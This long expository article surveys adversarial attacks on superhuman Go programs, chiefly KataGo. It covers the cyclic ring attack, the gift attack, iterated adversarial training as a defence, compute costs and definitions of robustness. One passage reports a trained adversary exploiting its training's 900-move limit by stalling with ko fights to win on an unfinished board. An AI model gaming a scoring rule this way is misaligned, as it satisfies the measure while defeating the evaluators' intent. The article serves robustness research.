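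An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, too many to check each one with the slow examiner. Lan and colleagues used the tested program's quick evaluation to rule out most of them and ran the examiner only on the rest. This usually made the search more than 100 times faster than checking every position.

They tested KataGo with 50 visits on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. By adding up to two stones, they found a position that badly distorted KataGo's estimate in 58% of the games, and one that made it choose a losing move in 68%. When KataGo played without search, both figures were 100%. Three amateur players checked 100 examples sampled from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. The players recognised every bad move by a program without search, but only 70% of those by programs that searched.

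These percentages are not comparable with the adversary's win rates. A game counted as a success if the researchers found a single bad position in it, whereas the adversary had to reach such a position by playing and then win. KataGo also used only 50 visits, and Wang and colleagues consider it superhuman above 128.

Wang and colleagues have a more basic objection. KataGo's network takes recent moves as input as well as the stones on the board, so when an evaluator adds a stone of KataGo's colour, the record implies that KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate an opponent's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

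Lan and colleagues' results suggest that the move history matters. In their main example, KataGo overlooks the capture of a large group after they add two stones. If the network's input lists White's last real move as the most recent one, KataGo finds the right reply even without search. Averaging the network's preferences over two move orders reduced the attack's success rate against KataGo without search from 84% to 58% for one added stone and from 100% to 89% for two.

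Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can win by following one simple rule. Whenever White threatens to separate two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and eventually surrounds and captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides from there, Black lost 40% of the games. A position like this can reveal a blind spot even if it would never occur in a real game.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found, and suggest training an opponent to do it. The cyclic adversary is trained to steer KataGo into positions with rings. Each game starts from an empty board, and KataGo chooses all its own moves on the way to the position in which it loses.

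## Why ordinary games did not reveal the weakness

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it misjudges one kind of shape. This mistake rarely matters when both players are trying to play well. The attack's stages are easiest to follow in a game that a person played by hand.

### The course of a cyclic game

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. In one game he played White against KataGo, which used 100,000 visits per move.

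By move 36, Pelrine had set up a small group in the upper right part of the board, and KataGo began to surround it. Filling the last gap in this ring of surrounding stones was KataGo's best move at move 95. By move 122, Pelrine had surrounded the ring from outside and only had to fill its remaining liberties before KataGo defended it. By move 210, KataGo could not save any of its stones in that part of the board, and it resigned.

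The black ring lies between two white groups, one inside it and one outside. Tseng and colleagues point out that Black can save the ring by capturing the inner group first, which is easy because that group has few liberties and cannot gain more. They say an amateur would defend correctly almost every time.

The attack can work against KataGo even when the attacker is careless. In another game, Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine handicap stones. At move 141 his encirclement still had many gaps, and the bot could easily have made its stones safe or captured important white ones. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost the ring and resigned.

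### Confidence until just before the capture

Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's estimate of its winning chances at every turn of its games against the adversary. For most of a typical game, the estimate was above 99%. It then fell sharply, often only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

The researchers measured KataGo's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A program that gives itself a 99% chance of winning gets an error of 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. In the games KataGo lost, its error stayed above its error in self-play games until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. Checking KataGo's estimates against the results of self-play games would therefore not have shown how wrong they could be.

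In some games the estimate swung back and forth before it settled. In one game it changed suddenly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone in the same place.

More search corrects the error only gradually. The table gives more detail on the ten lost positions in which Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more visits. An inconclusive move, such as a threat the opponent must answer, only postpones the decision. The last column covers six other positions, in which the ring was three moves from capture.

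| Visits | Winning move (of 10) | Inconclusive move (of 10) | Losing move (of 10) | Winning move, three-move traps (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In one of the ten positions, KataGo preferred a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000. It still fell into the sixth three-move trap at a million visits, but not at 2.5 million.

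The way KataGo's search chooses moves may explain why it can take so long to find a capture three moves away. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, moves elsewhere also appear to win, so the search has no basis for preferring the saving move. To favor it, the search must first follow the other moves as far as the capture often enough to lower their average values.

### Why rings rarely decide ordinary games

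David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimated in the comments on the 2023 LessWrong forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually reported as Go news.

If one game in 1,000 contained such a ring, a 400-game match would probably contain none. Even if a program lost every game that did contain one, its rating would barely change. Between evenly matched programs, losing an extra 0.1% of games lowers a program's rating by about 0.7 Elo points, far less than the margin of error in a 400-game match.

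A ring also reveals the weakness only if the opponent attacks it. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe during self-play, the side that could capture it has no reason to try. The ring survives, its owner may well win, and the value head learns from a result that seems to confirm its mistake. KataGo's rating games have the same problem, because the two networks come from the same training run.

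A human player who wants to win, and does not know that KataGo misjudges rings, would not try the attack. It gives up most of the board for a single capture, which is a terrible plan against an opponent who can see the danger.

The attack also needs a large board. Wang and colleagues ran their adversary on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 against KataGo with 8,192 visits, and it formed rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Researchers often use small boards to save computation, as Czarnecki and colleagues did with 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, but this weakness may not appear on a small board at all.

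A program sometimes saves a threatened group by chance, so winning such a game is weak evidence that it judged the group correctly. Partway through training, when the adversary was still attacking all kinds of large groups, it began to win less often against an early KataGo checkpoint while it improved against later ones. The Go expert who analysed the games thought that the early checkpoint played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners often do. Many of these moves were unnecessary, but some happened to save the group.

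### Weaknesses that ordinary play did expose

Go programs had other known weaknesses, which people could find because they occur in normal games. The best known involves ladders, long chases whose result may depend on a stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away. ELF OpenGo had already struggled with them against professionals. Wang and colleagues note that programs still misread ladders even with thousands of rounds of search per move. KataGo avoids the problem by using a separate algorithm to read ladders and giving the results to its network.

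Programs also occasionally overlooked that a very large group was about to be captured. KataGo's developers responded by adding liberty counts to the network's input. Another weakness was in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening sequence associated with the professional Mi Yuting. Some of its variations require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage, and KataGo learned them from a large collection of positions its developers added to its training.

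Each of these repairs required someone to know about the weakness first. Wang and colleagues' adversary found the attack before they learned that programs misjudge rings. They consider the weakness unusual because it affects top programs even when those programs search heavily, and because exploiting it consistently wins the game and does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. A memorised opening trap may stop working when the program varies its reply, but the cyclic attack can continue because the attacker can build the ring in different places and ways.

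### Is the ring itself the cause?

The main evidence that rings cause the error comes from edited positions. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. KataGo then judged them correctly, so the error is unlikely to apply to surrounded groups in general. Whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group made no consistent difference.

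Wu also proposed a mechanism based on how KataGo's convolutional network counts liberties. Each layer combines information from a small neighbourhood, here 3 by 3 points, so the network has to pass information from stone to stone over many layers to count a large group's liberties. For example, if the count from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network can pass a count of four to the western neighbour.

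Passing liberty counts from stone to stone works for a group that branches without closing, because each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the count can return to where it started and be added again. A ring with five liberties would appear to have ten after the count had gone round twice, and so look safe when it was close to capture. To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and large rings are so rare in the training games that learning it would help little. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

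*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts that this is the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his account, since KataGo fails at those problems only when there is a large ring. But his reply is better evidence that rings matter than that the network counts their liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network had too few examples. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts as input, so a full explanation would have to show why these do not correct the error.

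For further evidence, Wang and colleagues examined the network's activations, the numbers it calculates between its input and its output. Each of a layer's 256 channels holds one number for every point on the board. The researchers compared activations for pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken or unfinished in the other. The change hardly affected the score, and it did not affect the best moves or which groups could survive.

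The two positions in a pair produced little difference in earlier layers, but at layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. These channels also stood out when the researchers gave the same ring position to the attacked network and to a later version that had trained on rings. They behaved normally when the ring was already broken in both positions of a pair.

This supports the idea that the network responds to rings in particular. It does not show that these channels cause the error. To show that, researchers would have to change the channels and check whether KataGo's judgement improved. Wang and colleagues think the problem may begin earlier in the network, because the later version starts to diverge clearly from the attacked network around layer 21.

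### Other programs make the same mistake

Wang and colleagues next played their adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. The adversary still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so its predictions were often wrong. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000 rounds of search. With these settings, each program won most of its games against the attacked KataGo network playing at 128 visits, a level the researchers consider superhuman.

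| Opponent | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 132 | 8 | 6.1% | 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 142 | 5 | 3.5% | 1–8% |

These win rates are far below the adversary's 97% against KataGo, but they are remarkable for a player that loses to beginners. One of the researchers wrote in the LessWrong discussion that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250. He added that the adversary won its games against both programs by capturing rings.

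The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo do not show that these programs are safer than KataGo. Wu tested both on ring positions, along with MiniGo, also modelled on AlphaZero, and found that all three misjudged the positions badly. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may have habits that make a ring harder to set up, but he thought the main difference was that nobody had trained the adversary against them. Because the programs share the weakness, matches between them were unlikely to expose it.

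### Testing a different kind of network

The vulnerable programs were convolutional, as far as outsiders can tell, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether a different design would avoid the problem. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer. This kind of network divides the board into small patches and lets each patch exchange information directly with every other, so information about one side of a ring does not have to travel through all the stones in between. The program kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, but it started from scratch and learned only from self-play, so it could not learn the weakness from a convolutional program's games.

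The transformer program was strong, though weaker than KataGo when both used the same amount of computation per move. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, gives it an estimated rating of 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits, it played three games against two professionals. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points but lost to Ryan Li after falling behind in the flying dagger opening. In a rematch, Li agreed to avoid that opening, and the program won by 4 points. One ordinary game exposed the opening weakness, but none of the three revealed a problem with rings.

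The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program with 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned it, the adversary won 78% of games even when the program had 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took about 409 V100 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program's entire training. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times as much compute as training the program, so the result is stronger evidence that the weakness exists than that it takes little compute to find.

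In one of these games, the adversary had set up its inner group by move 49, and the program completed a ring around it at move 248. At move 255 the program captured the inner group, which is the defence a person would choose. But the adversary played back into the empty space and formed a new inner group. By move 283 the program could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

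The experiment shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional main network. It does not refute the other half of Wu's explanation, that there were too few rings to learn from. A transformer can still learn a shortcut that works for almost every group in its training games. Wu had said before the test that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or another design might solve the problem.

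*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) compared ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, with a convolutional network on rings from 24 games that Wang and colleagues' adversary had played against KataGo. According to Tseng and colleagues, the mixed network judged rings better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. The network's design may therefore affect how severe the error is, even if it is not the only cause.

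### Is self-play to blame?

Convolution is not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely candidate. Playing an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may give a program little incentive to explore unusual plans. Both sides can then settle into a style in which neither attacks rings. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the problem comes from deep learning more generally.

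The transformer test cannot separate these explanations, because that program, like KataGo, trained by self-play. ResTNet instead learned by imitating games by people and convolutional programs, and it still made errors with rings. Dangerous rings are presumably just as rare in those games, which suggests that a lack of examples matters whether or not a program produces its own training data. But many of the games came from programs that had learned by self-play, so ResTNet's errors do not rule out self-play as a cause.

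The two explanations can both be true. Self-play may produce too few games in which someone attacks a ring, and the network may therefore learn a rule that fails on rings. Wu reported that KataGo's evaluation of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months of its developers starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from such positions. This is consistent with a shortage of examples, although later adversaries still found rings that the retrained networks evaluated wrongly. A clearer test would train the same network design against a varied population of opponents and see whether it learned to evaluate rings without any training games started from ring positions.

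### Playing the attack by hand

Pelrine's strongest test was against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that other people ran and the highest-ranked bot available on the KGS server. He won 14 of 15 games. The usual 95% confidence interval for his win rate is wide, from 68% to 99.8%, but top professionals normally cannot beat such programs. He also won when he gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

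Pelrine also beat the transformer program by hand when it was using 65,536 visits. He was careful to leave the groups around the ring with many liberties, so the program could save itself only by noticing the danger early. According to Wang and colleagues, other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

The attack still takes skill. According to the LessWrong post, Pelrine is about a sixth-dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess. He had to surround the ring, judge how many moves the capture would take and hold enough of the rest of the board to win. A beginner can beat the adversary but could not necessarily beat KataGo by copying the adversary's play.

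One commenter on the post objected that calling these results human wins was misleading, since a computer had found the strategy at great expense. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. For an evaluator, it matters more that people could use the attack too. Once a person can learn a weakness from game records, ordinary human opponents may start to exploit it, and a win rate measured before then may no longer predict the attacked program's results.

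In August 2026 Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which a user uploaded to the Chinese news site. According to this account, he said researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, that people could do the same by playing chaotically, and that the method worked even when the program received nine stones. He also claimed that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the method.

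Ke may have been describing Wang and colleagues' work, since the weak program and nine-stone handicap in his account closely match their results. The item gives no game records, so his remarks are not independent evidence, and his claim about AlphaGo is speculation about a match that never took place. Chaotic play is also a poor description of the method. Wang and colleagues' random-play script failed once KataGo searched a little, while Pelrine won by carefully building one particular shape.

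## Testing defended programs with old and new adversaries

KataGo's developers learned from Wang and colleagues' games which positions the program misjudged, and in December 2022 they began training it on such positions. After this training, KataGo almost never lost to the original adversary, but it lost nearly half its games to a version of the adversary that had trained further against the defended network.

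Testing a defended program against the old adversary has the same flaw as testing it against sampled opponents. Wang and colleagues trained that adversary to exploit the old KataGo, so its losses to the new KataGo are weak evidence about what another opponent could do. A fresh adversary is one that trains against the defended program after the defence is finished, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an older adversary. Gleave and colleagues needed a fresh adversary to show that their retrained runner was still exploitable.

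### Training KataGo on rings

As a defence, Tseng and colleagues report, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from December 2022 started from handwritten positions modelled on the cyclic attack. KataGo still played both sides, but when a game starts close to the capture of the ring, the search is more likely to find it, and the result then trains the value head to recognise that the ring is in danger.

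Go players on the internet found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged. The developers added these to its training too, and the share of self-play games starting from positions with such rings grew to a few tenths of a percent. That is still a small part of the roughly 14% of self-play games that start from positions KataGo would rarely reach on its own, including the flying dagger opening.

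The last network before the change lost all 50 of its games against the original adversary while using 200 visits. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a network released in May 2023, whose last 13% of training included ring positions. It lost 118 of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 with 1,600 visits. By the formula for unbeaten records, its loss rate against this adversary at 1,600 visits is below 1%. Networks of three different sizes improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data.

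### The defended networks against fresh adversaries

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary, first against a slightly earlier defended network and then against the May 2023 one. The adversary won 188 of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the ring had moved from a corner of the board to the middle of one side. Its win rate against the undefended network fell from 97% to 56%, so it had not become better at attacking KataGo in general.

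Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. The December 2023 network had 3.3 times as much training with ring positions as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much. The table gives the adversaries' win rates.

| KataGo network | Old adversary | Fresh adversary, 4,096 visits | Fresh adversary, more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 0% at 1,600 visits | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
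| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

For the first two networks, the old adversary is the original one. For the May 2024 network, it is the cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games. KataGo's developers added positions from that adversary to the training games in February 2024, and its win rate dropped to 3%, a faster decline than the original adversary's. Tseng and colleagues then trained the new adversary, which forms a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games.

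The fresh adversaries' win rates rise from one network to the next, but this does not show that KataGo became easier to exploit. Each win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the network is, and it depends on how well one training run went. For example, the adversary trained against the May 2024 network beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games with 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against the December 2023 network won only 27%.

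People could still carry out these attacks, with varying difficulty. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, Pelrine failed more than 20 times to copy the attack on the December 2023 network before he beat it at 512 visits. In the game he won, he surrounded the ring and then threatened to cut off a group of stones attached to it. KataGo let him capture those stones. It could then have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. Pelrine's threat was also a valuable move in itself, and he thinks this may have hidden the danger to the ring.

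The attack with the larger ring was much easier to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. A strong amateur who had studied the adversary's games could therefore still exploit the weakness after the network had trained on rings for a year.

### The gift attack

To look for weaknesses unrelated to rings, Tseng and colleagues went back to an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings. They trained it further against the December 2023 network, starting at 4 visits and working up to 512. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, and its training used about 6% as much compute as KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

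The attack depends on the superko rule against repeating an earlier board position. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has a single stone in a small space next to a dead group of the adversary's. For no good reason, it adds a second stone beside the first.
2. The adversary plays one stone and captures both.
3. KataGo would now like to recapture that one stone. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before KataGo added its second stone, so the rule forbids it.
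4. KataGo has to play somewhere else first, and the adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye. Its dead group is now alive.

In one of the games on the website, KataGo estimated by move 24 that it had a 98% chance of winning. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would save the adversary's group. KataGo offered one at move 344 and the group survived. KataGo still seemed to be ahead until move 366, when it made the same mistake on the left side and lost.

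KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves those rules forbid. In the discussion of *Beyond the board*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, Wu reports that changing the type of superko rule in these positions did not change the network's raw predictions. He points out that the type of rule almost never matters and that similar shapes occur in normal games, where they are harmless because the moves come in a different order. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as safe and ignores the rare case in which the rule reverses the result.

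Unlike the cyclic attack, the gift attack works only when KataGo searches little. The harmful consequences are only two or three moves away, so a somewhat deeper search finds them, and the adversary's win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine copied the attack successfully against KataGo without search but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He suspects that the attacker has to get KataGo to search that part of the board enough to offer the gift, but not enough to find the consequences.

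The gift adversary won no games against the original undefended KataGo, even at 4 visits. However, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the adversary's games, so the weakness was not introduced by the defence or limited to recent networks. The adversary had probably become too specialised to steer other networks into those positions. The developers also added gift positions to KataGo's training, and the adversary then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

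This adversary also learned to exploit a rule of its own training, which ended games at 900 moves and scored the unfinished board. It dragged games out with long ko fights, and 59% of them reached the limit. It could have won these games from positions it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues began counting games at the limit as losses for the adversary, which reduced the share to 22%, and then increased the penalty until the stalling stopped.

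### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could only add positions from attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to find and remove the weaknesses systematically, with a procedure called iterated adversarial training. They started with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. The victim trains against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stops rising.
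2. The adversary trains against the new victim until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or has used up its computing budget.

In the first step, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. Each self-play game provides twice as much training data for the policy head as a game against the adversary, because the network learns from both sides' moves. The adversary's games therefore made up about 10% of that data. In earlier tests by Tseng and colleagues, mixtures with 20% or more from the adversary's games often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 5% or less it learned the defence more slowly.

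In the first step, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training with, although it rarely reached 100% even against such a weak player. The victims kept losing at very low visit counts.

Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim. With at least 16 visits, a victim usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, including those it had not met for several rounds. Its training data still contained games from every round, which may explain why it didn't forget the older attacks. The adversaries could also usually beat the victims from earlier rounds, even though the adversaries' training data no longer included their older games.

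The grid also shows that testing each defence with a single adversary can be misleading. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new adversary did badly against the new victim when the victim used 16 or more visits. An evaluator who stopped after one of those rounds might have declared the defence successful. But adversary 9 later beat the victims from all the rounds, even at 4,096 visits, so they had been vulnerable all along. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first attack that had some success.

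Victim 9, the final victim, beat adversaries 1 to 8. Adversary 9 was trained afterwards against victim 9 using at most 512 visits, but it still won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536.

All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was very large in round 2, involved ko fights in rounds 7 and 8, and shrank to a small diamond in round 9. A person would defend against all of them in the same way, but the victims had to learn each variation almost separately.

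Wu offers an explanation in his comments on *Beyond the board*. Rings vary in size, whether they have an eye, how many liberties each group has and many other respects, so there are enormously many combinations. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but they come up often enough in self-play for the network to learn them. Once an adversary has found one kind of ring that works, little pushes it to explore others. If he is right, each round of training repairs one or two flaws and leaves many others.

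### Adversaries from outside the rounds

Adversary 9 descended from adversaries that had trained against all the earlier victims, an advantage an outside attacker might not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary against victim 9 alone, starting from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim.

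This adversary makes KataGo build its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by a one-point gap. The shape is normally strong because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect by playing in the other. The adversary surrounds the whole ring and then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo connects, filling the ring's last liberty, and loses the entire ring on the next move. It could have avoided this by capturing one of the many adversary stones that were one move from capture.

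At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4% of games. An adversary fine-tuned from the finished cyclic adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. This second adversary passes on its first few moves. When it does this as Black, KataGo could pass too and win at once through komi, but a setting that discourages early passing stops KataGo from doing so. With the setting turned off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black, although Tseng and colleagues think that training without the setting would have produced another cyclic attack.

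Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim's 512, so they might have won by searching more. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search to 64 visits, these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their victims. They also won some games with no search. The extra search was therefore not the main reason they won.

Testing with only these two adversaries would have made victim 9 look fairly safe at 4,096 visits, a setting at which adversary 9 won 59% of games. Progress in this kind of training is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to win against deep search, so an adversary that seems to have stopped improving may not have reached its limit.

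### The effect on ordinary strength

Victim 9 became weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended network won 66% of their games. Tseng and colleagues estimate the loss at 107 Elo points, which leaves victim 9 with a rating of about 5,017, still more than 1,100 points above the best human. (This estimate relies on the same chain of comparisons as KataGo's other ratings on the human scale.)

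The defence may not account for the whole loss. To keep the experiment simple, Tseng and colleagues trained the victims under a single rule set and turned off several features of KataGo's normal training, such as handicap games. A run with the same simplifications but no games against an adversary would show how much of the loss came from the defence.

KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger while they trained on rings, but the attack made up a far smaller share of their training than of victim 9's. They also had more ordinary training over the same period, and the newest ones had a better design, so a small loss of strength from the ring training could have gone unnoticed.

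A change of design may improve results against both sampled and adversarial opponents. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the mixed network ResTNet won 60.9% of its games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional one. ResTNet also did better on rings, but that result came from the original adversary's games, so this was another test against an old attack.

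### Did the defences make attacks more expensive?

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. The ratio is about 15 to 1 without the 1,005 GPU-days spent on adversary 9, which no victim trained against. Tseng and colleagues think a better curriculum could have saved 420 GPU-days of adversary training in round 4.

The ratio of the compute spent finding an attack to the compute spent removing it can be read as favouring either side. A defender can remove a known attack with a small fraction of the compute used to find it, but must first find any unknown attack, and finding attacks used nearly all the compute. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, because a new attack succeeded against every defence they tried, often with a small share of the victim's training compute.

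The next table compares how much training the cyclic adversaries took. Each total includes the training of any earlier adversary that the listed one started from. The undefended network is the version that Wang and colleagues patched against the pass attack.

| Target | Starting point | Total GPU-days | GPU-days since starting point | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | Random weights | 1,206 | 1,206 | 94% |
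| May 2023 network | Original adversary | 3,378 | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | Adversary for May 2023 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 network | Adversary for May 2023 | 3,671 | 293 | 75% |
| Victim 9 | Adversary 8 | 7,337 | 1,005 | 59% |
| Victim 9 | Early checkpoint | 1,401 | 1,237 | 4% |
| Victim 9 | Original adversary | 2,434 | 211 | 5% |

The clearest evidence that a defence increased the compute needed for an attack comes from comparing two adversaries that passed through the same early checkpoint. After 1,206 GPU-days, the original adversary won 94% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. After 1,401 GPU-days, the adversary trained against victim 9 won 4%. Training varies between runs, so a single pair cannot reliably show how much more compute was needed, but the gap is very large. The defence brought no such gain at low visits. The adversary trained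 against victim 9 was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the undefended network.

Deeper search also helps the defended networks more than the undefended one. The original adversary won 82% of games against the undefended network at a million visits, while none of the new adversaries won more than 56% against a defended KataGo network or victim 9 at 65,536 visits.

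The May 2024 result makes this less reassuring for defenders. Wang and colleagues had estimated by eye from a graph that their fine-tuned adversary might need about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network. A year later, Tseng and colleagues started from that adversary and won 75% of games against a network with far more training on rings, using only 293 further GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the network. The networks differ in design, so the two cases are not strictly comparable, but an attacker who already has a working adversary may be able to adapt it with little compute.

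In each experiment, the attacker was also the last to adapt, training against a program that could no longer change. When KataGo's developers adapted last, in February 2024, they reduced the win rates of two successful adversaries to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues tested the situation of anyone who downloads a network and keeps using it. A developer who keeps adding new attacks to the training may do better, at least against attackers who adapt more slowly.

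Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a robust Go program. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce varied adversaries. Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be. Nine rounds were not enough, and many more might not be enough if Wu is right about the number of different rings. Tseng and colleagues also propose methods that train a population of strategies, such as policy-space response oracles, and defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

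### KataGo networks since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the last of its size that Tseng and colleagues tested. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but testing them would have required the researchers to change their software. A limited search in October 2026 found no published test of a new adversary against any later KataGo network.

In summer 2026, KataGo released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, promises fewer misreadings in complicated fights but does not mention rings. The new design alone is not a reason to assume that the weakness is gone, because Tseng and colleagues' own transformer program was vulnerable to the cyclic attack. However, their program was much weaker and had never trained on ring positions, so their result does not show whether KataGo's new networks are vulnerable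 too.

Shin Jin-seo won with ordinary play in July 2026, so his win did not test this weakness either. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the professional Park Jung-sang attributes the result to people improving over ten years of training with programs.

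## How to run and report an adversarial evaluation

Anyone who tests KataGo's newer networks first has to decide what counts as a robust program, because an opponent with enough computing can beat any program that plays imperfectly. Tseng and colleagues offer three definitions, based on how the program compares with a person, how much computing it takes to train an adversary, and how much extra search helps the program against one.

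### Three definitions of robustness

A program is human-robust in a given environment if a person of ordinary skill could not get a substantially better result by taking over some of its decisions. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses which decisions to hand over, but the person has no hindsight and must get the better result consistently and intentionally. In Go, the environment is a set of opponents, and a better result normally means a win instead of a loss.

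KataGo fails this standard. During a cyclic attack, the observer could hand KataGo's move to an amateur while the ring can still be saved, and the amateur would capture the group inside it. Against the gift attack, the amateur would not offer the two stones.

The observer picks the moment so that the person doesn't have to predict the program's blunders. The result has to be intentional because some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may accidentally remove stones that an adversary needs later. Naming the environment rules out contrived opponents, such as one that plays far better than the program but resigns as soon as a person takes over. An evaluator can make the standard stricter by choosing a professional instead of an amateur, or by also counting interventions that merely improve the score by more than, say, five points. Tseng and colleagues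 didn't need a stricter standard because every program they tested failed the weakest one.

Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computing that can produce a successful adversary. For a program π with a fixed amount of computing per move, it is

R(π, p) = min C(T), over training methods T

where C(T) is the computing that method T uses. A method counts only if its adversary wins at least a share 1 − p of its games against π and uses no more computing per move than π does. With p at 10%, for example, the adversary has to win 90% of its games.

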